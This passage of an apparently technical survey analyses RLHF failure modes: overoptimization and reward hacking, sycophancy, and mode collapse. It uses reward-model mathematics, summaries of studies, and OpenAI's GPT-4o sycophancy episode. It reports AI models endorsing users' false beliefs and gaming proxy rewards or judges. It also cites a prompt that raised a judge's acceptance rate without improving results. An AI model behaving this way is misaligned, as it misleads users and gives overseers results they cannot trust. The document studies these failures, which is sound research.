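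Applied to the gap, the formula shows that the gap widens when the proxy's error and its score rise together. Gaikwad assumes that they do, so the theorem can't establish that they rise together in any actual reward model. Answers can also improve while the gap widens, as they do with every increase in pressure in the previous section's example of independent noise. Gaikwad also claims that the gap grows without limit, but the same paper assumes that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1. A more careful version of the theorem applies only up to a certain pressure.

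### The case for several causes

Casper and colleagues classify reward hacking as a problem with the reward model and mode collapse as a problem with the policy. They say the policy problems can arise even when the learned reward accurately reflects human evaluations. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training text, while reinforcement learning encourages it to give high-scoring answers with high probability, whatever their original frequency. In the same paragraph they mention OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration on question answering. They don't list over-refusal as a separate problem, but they note that raters who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers.

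They don't consider every loss of variety a failure. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time, instead of "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

But their categories overlap. Sycophancy appears under biased raters, under raters whom a model can mislead, and under policies that seek influence. One of the policy problems even works through the reward. If the base model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself, and training then reinforces it. A defender of the single-cause view could use this to explain calibration loss.

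Raheja and Pochhi assign a cause and a remedy to each failure:

| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overoptimization | Error in the proxy reward | Early stopping, KL penalty |
| Length hacking | Bias in the reward model | Length normalization |
| Mode collapse | Weak regularization | Stronger KL penalty |
| Preference collapse | No regularization | Preference-matching RLHF |
| Likelihood displacement | Asymmetric gradient in DPO | IPO, regularization |
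| Distribution shift | Limits of a fixed dataset | Online or hybrid training |

(Regularization here means any limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model. Preference collapse is the loss of minority preferences, and likelihood displacement is DPO's tendency to lower the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones.)

These are fewer causes than they appear, because the first two are both errors in the reward and the next two differ only in how weak the penalty is. Raheja and Pochhi also contradict themselves about mode collapse, which their introduction attributes to a KL penalty that is too strong. They leave out sycophancy, calibration and over-refusal, so their table can't show that the five failures have separate causes. Among the single-cause texts, Lambert and Calandra's list of traits, Wang's four levels and Gaikwad's eighteen laws all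 omit calibration loss, so anyone who attributes all five failures to one cause is extending these arguments to cases they don't cover.

### Narrow, middle and wide readings

How much the single-cause view explains also depends on what counts as an error in the reward. For a given answer, let r be the proxy reward, t the true reward, and h the score that would reproduce the raters' judgments perfectly. Then

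r − t = (r − h) + (h − t)

On the narrow reading, the only cause is r − h, the reward model's failure to match the raters' judgments. The middle reading adds h − t, the difference between those judgments and what the developers want. The wide reading counts any difference between the whole training objective and what the developers want, including differences that remain when r equals t.

The three readings match the three categories of Casper and colleagues fairly well. The narrow reading covers problems with the reward model, the middle one adds problems with human feedback, and the wide one adds problems with the policy. Padding that no rater would have liked fits the narrow reading. Flattery that raters do prefer requires at least the middle one. If a policy gives everyone the same excellent poem, only the wide reading applies, because each copy deserves its high score. An automatic check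 does not imitate raters, so any error in what it measures belongs with the middle reading.

Gaikwad, like Wang and colleagues, defines error against a true reward for single answers, which is the middle reading. Lambert and Calandra are harder to place. Their explanation of refusals involves a reward that overvalues certain phrases, but their notion of objective mismatch also includes mismatches with the developers' tests, which is closer to the wide reading.

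The wide reading is nearly impossible to refute. Suppose training produces one policy when it could have produced another that the developers would have preferred. Either the objective ranked the preferred policy higher and training failed to find the best solution, or the objective doesn't match the developers' preference and is therefore flawed. Because this argument works for any unwanted result of successful training, calling the objective flawed describes the result without explaining it. The argument applies even to a habit of refusing that a model copied from its SFT examples, since SFT also has an objective.

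A defender can reply that the wide reading still tells developers what to repair. If a model gives everyone the same poem, they should add a reward for variety instead of collecting more comparisons of single poems. Gaikwad offers something close to this defence, presenting the theory as a perspective rather than a definitive impossibility theorem and using it to suggest what developers can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but a reward for variety does nothing about flattery. A single cause was attractive in practice because one repair might help with everything, and the wide reading loses that advantage. The narrow and middle readings keep it, and experiments can contradict them.

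### Four tests

One test is whether the failure grows with optimization pressure on a fixed reward. Researchers can lower β, train for longer or increase N in best-of-N, and measure the failure at each setting. If refusals become more common, the covariance formula implies that the proxy scores them above average. Those scores may still be right, since correct answers become more common in the same way. To show that the scores are wrong, researchers need an independent measure of quality, such as a gold reward.

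A failure need not grow steadily as optimization pressure rises. In the first section's example with three answers, B's share rises from 30% to 38% as β falls to 1, then drops to 5% at β = 0.25 because C's share grows. A researcher who compared only the first and last policies would conclude that optimization suppresses B. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among sampled answers, in which the true reward can also fall immediately, or fall and then recover. If a failure is equally common at every pressure, optimization isn't making it worse, but the starting model may already have had a habit that the proxy overrates.

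If a failure persists under a perfect reward at the same optimization pressure, reward error isn't necessary for it, and neither the narrow nor the middle reading can fully explain it, though reward error may still make it worse. If the failure disappears, reward error was necessary in that experiment. A reward that copied the raters exactly would remove only r − h, so a failure that persists under that reward but disappears under the true one comes from the raters.

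Researchers don't have the true reward for open-ended text, but they can train a policy directly on the gold reward, use tasks with known answers, or work out the optimal policy on paper. They also need to decide in advance what "perfect" means. Otherwise a defender of the claim could say, whenever a failure persists, that the reward can't have been perfect, which brings back the wide reading. For best-of-N, a perfect reward only has to rank answers correctly, but with a KL penalty it also has to get the sizes of the differences right, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

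One test is to check whether a failure already occurs in the pretrained and SFT models, before any reward optimization. If it is common there, reward optimization isn't necessary for it. RLHF may still make it more frequent, so researchers need to measure its rate on the same prompts before and after RLHF. If the failure first appears after RLHF, something in RLHF is responsible, but that could just as easily be the new prompts or the raters' tastes as errors in the reward model.

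It is hard to find a model free of reward optimization. A DPO model has an implicit reward, and an SFT model may have learned from answers that a reward model selected or an RLHF-trained model wrote. Optimization can also happen through the prompt. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

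The claim can be tested by repairing the reward while keeping the policy's distance from the reference model about the same. If one repair reduces all five failures, a shared error is the most likely explanation. Lowering the optimization pressure with a larger KL penalty (β) isn't an adequate substitute, because it tends to undo whatever training added, good or bad. That is why Raheja and Pochhi can recommend a KL penalty for both overoptimization and mode collapse while giving them different causes.

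If the repair reduces only one failure, the result is less clear. A reward can be wrong in several unrelated ways, and correcting a bias toward long answers gives no reason to expect less flattery. In that case, "reward error" is a category of causes rather than a single cause. A repair can also make another failure worse, as the policy shifts to something else the proxy scores too highly. Gaikwad states a similar law for written principles, that they close some loopholes and open others.

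All four tests can also show that a cause is necessary without showing that it is sufficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SFT model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and that strong optimization on biased ratings raises this to 40%. The rate stays at 5% with unbiased ratings and the same optimization, and with biased ratings and almost no optimization, so the increase needs both the bias and the optimization. Optimization could likewise be necessary for all five failures, while each also needed a second cause of its own. Developers could then reduce all five by raising β, which would lose some of RLHF's improvements, or they could keep those improvements and look for five separate repairs.

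## Does sycophancy come from the optimizer or from the people who rate answers?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a detailed theory of how biased ratings and optimization combine to produce sycophancy. They prove that optimization makes a model more sycophantic when its reward favours agreement in a particular sense, and that biased raters can produce such a reward even if the reward model copies their judgments perfectly. They count an answer as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. This excludes empty praise and mistakes that the model would make without any hint from the user.

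### How optimization changes the rate of agreement

Let g(y) be any feature of an answer, such as whether it endorses the user's false belief (1) or not (0), and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the factor in the formula for the optimal policy. Z is the average of w over the reference model's answers, so the average of g under the policy is E_ref[g·w]/Z. Subtracting its average under the reference model gives

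E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The last step uses the definition of covariance. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so they write βr instead of r/β. Gaikwad's formula in the previous section gives the effect of a small increase in pressure on the current policy. This identity gives the whole change from reference model to finished policy, and computing that change requires only the reward and the reference model's answers.

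For a yes-or-no feature, let p be the share of reference answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of w among those answers and m₀ its average among the rest. The change in agreement is then

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model can either agree or name Canberra. The reference model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. At β = 1, the factors for agreeing and correcting are e ≈ 2.72 and 1, so Z = 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 1.34. The rate of agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34 ≈ 0.20, doubling to about 40%. At β = 0.25, the rate reaches 93%.

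The same reward does less damage when the reference model is better. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the policy agrees 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 36% at β = 0.25. If the reference model never agrees, neither does the optimal policy.

A reward that favours corrections on average can still increase agreement. Suppose half of the reference model's answers correct the user and score 1, while the other half agree with the user. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are so persuasive that they score 4, for an average of 0.2. Optimization lowers agreement from 50% to 44% at β = 2, but raises it to 58% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5, because the exponential increasingly favours the few persuasive answers as β falls. The two groups' average rewards determine whether agreement rises or falls only when optimization is weak.

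Shapira and colleagues prove a similar identity for best-of-N. Let U(y) be the share of reference answers that score no higher than y. The change in g is N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)), so when N is large, best-of-N also favours whatever is common among the very highest-scoring answers.

### How a lean among raters becomes a gap in reward

If raters choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity learns the log-odds of their choices exactly. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters pick the answer that agrees with a mistaken user over the one that corrects the user. The agreeing answer then scores log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β).

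| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement, from 20% at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

In this example, the reward model matches the raters' judgments exactly. In the notation of the previous section, r − h is zero and the whole error is h − t, the raters' own bias. Collecting more comparisons would measure that bias more precisely but would not reduce it.

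When there are many possible answers, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. The kind of answer raters choose more often can therefore have the lower average reward. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against nine of every ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average reward is about 0.09 higher for corrections, because the log-odds of the few lopsided losses outweigh those of the many narrow wins.

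Real choices don't fit the formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also calculate how strong the bias must be to guarantee a gap. If the probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, a bias in log-odds larger than ε/[δ(1 − δ)] guarantees one. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.22. A 60–40 preference for agreement exceeds it, while a 55–45 preference, at 0.20, is slightly below it.

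Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may have the same misconception as the user. Shared misconceptions should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters.

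### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. It predicted 71.3% of new pairs correctly, roughly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

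Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between two answers to a user's misconception, one that endorsed it convincingly and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so some were probably misled by good writing rather than pleased by agreement. Fact-checking tools might help such raters, but would do little about raters who recognize flattery and like it.

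The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Users often deserve agreement, though, and preferring it is a bias only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's verdicts matched the human majority's 92% of the time.

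| Human comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets, close to the hypothetical 60% above. But the gap was often largest where the user was right, as with valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, where it was 14.5 points. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

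Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, but the three sets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

Their results also suggest how sycophancy could come from the reward model. If raters favor agreement mostly when the user is right, a reward model could learn to favor it whether or not the user is right. The raters would have made no mistake, and the error would be r − h, as on the narrow reading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the comparisons to check it.

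### More optimization, more sycophancy?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a model told to endorse the user's mistake and 64 from a model told to correct it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

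They then applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had used another model's answers to determine which prompts were which, so the prediction carried over from one model to another. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version on the full set of prompts.

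This is good evidence that optimization amplifies the reward's preference, whatever that preference is. It doesn't show where the preference came from, because the experiment measured the reward model's scores, not the raters' judgments. The 30–40% figure also depends on answers written on request, which may differ from those a model would give unprompted.

An effect that changes direction from prompt to prompt may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising a text more when the user says they like it, changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N with up to 32 samples reduced the changed answers and repeated mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the biased praise and repeated mistakes increased.

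Repeating mistakes about poems therefore became rarer under one method and more common under the other, with the same reward model. The covariance identity allows this because the covariance depends on the starting model and the prompt as well as the reward. The best-of-N experiment used answers from a version of an earlier model, Claude 1.3, trained only to be helpful. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between reward model and optimization method to later work.

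Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a cleaner test of optimization pressure, with no human raters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and had another language model score the answers against a written rubric. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one policy on a rubric that rewarded it and another on one that rewarded its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

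Inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points more common with the first kind of rubric after 10 training steps, 1.1 points after 250 and 3.0 points after 1,000, when the rates were still only 39.9% and 36.9%. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. An optimizer can evidently make a model more sycophantic without human raters if the scoring favours agreement.

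### Sycophancy before any reward

Sycophancy also appears in models that were never optimized against a reward, which suggests that the reward is not its only source. In a 2022 test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two positions. Larger models sided with the user more often, and the number of RLHF steps, including zero, made little difference. Perez and colleagues suspected that models learn this behavior from pretraining text, which may contain many conversations between people who already agree.

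OpenAI's base models behaved differently. On the test's questions about language research, the 175-billion-parameter davinci gave the user's preferred answer an average probability of about 54%, where 50% is neutral. Changing how the prompt ended or how answers were scored made little difference. Of two later OpenAI models fine-tuned by the same method on different data, text-davinci-002 was far more sycophantic than text-davinci-001. So pretraining doesn't always produce sycophancy, and the fine-tuning data affect how sycophantic a model becomes.

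Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The table gives the results. The pushback rate is how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The opinion rate is how often it took the user's side in the Perez test. The social score averages several habits in giving advice, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a questionable premise.

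| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
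| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training, which used DPO or a related method, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT had already brought every score to at least 92% of its level after preference training. The largest increase after SFT came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no raters and raised OLMo 3's agreement with opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

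Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers. In all three models' comparisons, preferred answers scored higher along this direction than rejected ones, so the comparisons favoured sycophancy by this measure. But the SFT examples scored about as high on average for two of the three models, and training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as comparisons. The highest-scoring SFT examples tended to be subjective and full of words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness.

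These results rule out the reward as the only source of sycophancy, but raters may still contribute to it. Developers generated many of the SFT examples with larger models that had been through preference training. If one company's raters preferred agreement, another company's model could therefore learn to agree by imitating those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this route. Their three models are also small, and none went through the PPO training used in the standard recipe.

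Training a model to use a warm tone may encourage it to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot answers to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For comparison, they also fine-tuned two of the five models on cold, concise rewrites of the same answers. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.

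This training involved no reward, but all five models had already been through instruction tuning, and warmth may have brought out a habit they had picked up before. Rewarding warmth could have a similar effect. If a reward depends only on whether an answer is warm, the covariance identity implies that it raises agreement with mistaken users whenever the reference model's warm answers agree with them more often than its cold ones do. Raters could then make a model more sycophantic without preferring false statements to true ones.

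### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the best-known case, the GPT-4o update described in the first section. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

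OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update combined several modifications, including a change to how ChatGPT used memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

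The identity shows how a change in the mix of rewards could have this effect. When optimization is weak, the change in a behaviour is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β, and the covariance with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the covariances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the main reward and +0.03 with the thumbs-up reward. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs-up reward has 30%, the total covariance is −0.005 and training reduces agreement. With equal weights it is +0.005 and training increases agreement, although the two rewards and β are unchanged.

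OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The users' approval was probably genuine, so a reward model that predicted their thumbs-up more accurately could have had the same bias. This fits the middle reading, although OpenAI calls its assessment early and gives no weights or sycophancy rates to check it against.

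### What a better reward could repair

Sharma and colleagues told the helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal reward that always ranked truthful answers higher would have cut this to about 25%. In those remaining cases, presumably none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The reward model therefore caused most of the sycophancy in this experiment, although the starting model had been told to be sycophantic.

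They also tried starting the conversation that the reward model scored with a request for truthful answers. With the same number of samples, this reduced sycophancy compared with the unmodified reward model, but by much less than the ideal reward did.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty that exactly prevents an increase in agreement is β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if the reward already discourages agreement. In the Sydney example it is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing. They prove that, of the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

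The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Even with a perfect detector, this version of the penalty would only keep sycophancy at the reference model's level, so a model that sided with mistaken users 60% of the time after SFT would still do so at that rate after RLHF.

The middle reading therefore explains better than the narrow one how RLHF can add to sycophancy, since even a perfect copy of the raters' judgments would keep their bias. But neither reading explains the sycophancy these models had before any reward optimization, which has to come from the text and examples they learned to imitate.

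The rate of sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers commonly train assistants like these on human or AI feedback, so such training evidently doesn't always produce a high rate, at least on artificial prompts.

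The prompt also affects sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, with no further training of either model.

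## Would outputs lose diversity even under a perfect reward?

Mode collapse, unlike sycophancy, doesn't require any answer to score higher than it deserves. If two jokes are equally good, a policy that always tells the first earns the same average reward as one that alternates between them. Because the reward scores one answer at a time, variety can never raise the average, and it lowers the average if one joke scores even slightly higher. The most informative of the earlier tests here is whether the failure persists under a perfect reward, and for the optimal policy the answer can be derived mathematically.

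### What the optimal policy implies

Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means harder optimization. The optimal policy is then π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(ηr(y)) / Z, and its KL divergence from the reference model is

KL = η · E[r] − log Z

As η rises, log Z changes at the rate E[r]. The average reward E[r] changes at the rate Var(r), which is Gaikwad's covariance formula with the reward itself as the feature. The product rule gives

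dKL/dη = E[r] + η · Var(r) − E[r] = η · Var(r)

where the variance is over the current policy's answers. The derivation doesn't assume anything about whether r is correct. Any reward that differs between answers, including the true one, moves the policy away from the reference model.

Moving away is not quite the same as losing variety. The entropy H of the policy's answers changes at the rate

dH/dη = −Cov(log π_ref, r) − η · Var(r)

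The second term always reduces entropy. The first increases it if the reward favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. Both effects occur in the first section's example, where three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the best was the rarest.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
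| Equally likely answers with the same entropy | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

As η grows without limit, only answers tied for the highest reward keep any noticeable probability.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Raters often disagree because their tastes differ, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what RLHF does with such disagreement. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative. The two rewards differ by the log-odds of the raters' choice, so r(y) can be set to log p, and the optimal policy is

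π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer y and the reference model is neutral, then at β = 0.1 the odds that the policy outputs y are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51–49 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the policy's outputs.

In the previous section, the same arithmetic amplified raters' bias toward agreement, but here neither the majority nor the minority has to be wrong.

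*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. That is correct, but the minority's answer in the 80–20 example meets this standard even when it appears only once in a million replies.

The harm from sharpening depends on the question. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the vote. A model that picks the first option 99% of the time would misrepresent the public. But much disagreement between raters is thought to be random error. Where it is, sharpening works like a majority vote and removes some of the noise.

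Their remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts. KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is large when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy H(π). Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximizes

E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The optimal policy becomes π ∝ π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α). With β still at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the policy gives the 80% majority's preferred answer 99.9% of the time at α = 0.2, 94% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 1. A larger α weakens both the reward and the reference model's own preferences. Raising β instead would weaken the reward just as much but leave those preferences at full strength.

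People usually get more variety by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each token separately. This is risky for long answers. If a higher temperature raised the chance of a nonsense token from 0.01% to 1% per step, the share of 200-token answers containing at least one would rise from 2% to 87%. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers, so the best answer remains the most likely one.

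Slocum and colleagues tested this with a DPO version of the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the HH-RLHF comparisons. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the ordinary DPO model twice wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. With α at twice β, the doctors were Alanna and Emma Hughes, and the patients were a mother and a sister. They also sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than adjusting the temperature on all nine combinations and beat every sampling method they tried on six.

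Increasing diversity further eventually lowered quality. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, but the more varied model beat it by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems, where a model had 128 attempts and needed only one to succeed. The change also improved calibration. Since the preference comparisons stayed the same throughout, the original objective caused at least part of the loss of variety.

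### When the reference model outweighs the raters

Besides sharpening, bias in the reference model can make minority and even majority preferences disappear. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that RLHF fails to reproduce human preferences even with an oracle reward, one that represents them exactly. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model recommends coffee 99 times in 100. At β = 1, the odds of tea are (0.01 × 0.7)/(0.99 × 0.3), so the policy recommends tea only about 2% of the time. At β = 0.1 it recommends tea 98% of the time, which underrepresents the people who prefer coffee. A β of about 0.16 would match the 70% preference for tea, but a prompt with a different starting split would need a different value.

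Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They looked for its precondition in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length is responsible, because an answer's probability shrinks with every added token. But this comparison covers only two exact texts, and an opinion that a model can word in thousands of ways may be common even if each wording is rare.

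One proposal is to drop the reference model from the penalty and reward entropy with a weight of 1, which is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which exactly matches the proportions implied by the raters' choices. Applied to every possible string, this would produce a lot of gibberish, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. The proposal therefore keeps the KL penalty for text that is improbable under the reference model.

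On Llama-2-7B, preference matching reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Yet the matched policies had lower entropy than ordinary RLHF policies in every reported setting for that model. Reproducing preferences between pairs of answers evidently doesn't guarantee more varied output.

### Collapse with a perfect check

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to print either 1 or 2 at random. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. This reward is perfect as a judgment of single answers. Yet in all but one of the ordinary training runs, across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up printing only one of the numbers. In most runs it was 1, which the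 model had already favoured before training. Disagreement among raters can't explain this collapse, because the experiment had no raters.

The formula for the optimal policy explains part of this. With equal rewards, the two numbers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, like the honest and dishonest passes in the earlier programming example, so the rarer one stays rarer. A small difference in reward is worse for diversity. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward number by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Penalizing distance with the forward KL, which swaps the roles of the policy and reference model, doesn't reliably preserve diversity.

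But keeping the original ratio is not the same as losing one answer altogether, and a few runs apparently settled on 2, which the formula rules out. Some of the collapse must therefore come from the way training searches for the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could account for it. When gradient ascent maximizes average reward alone, the probabilities of two outcomes i and j change according to

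d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

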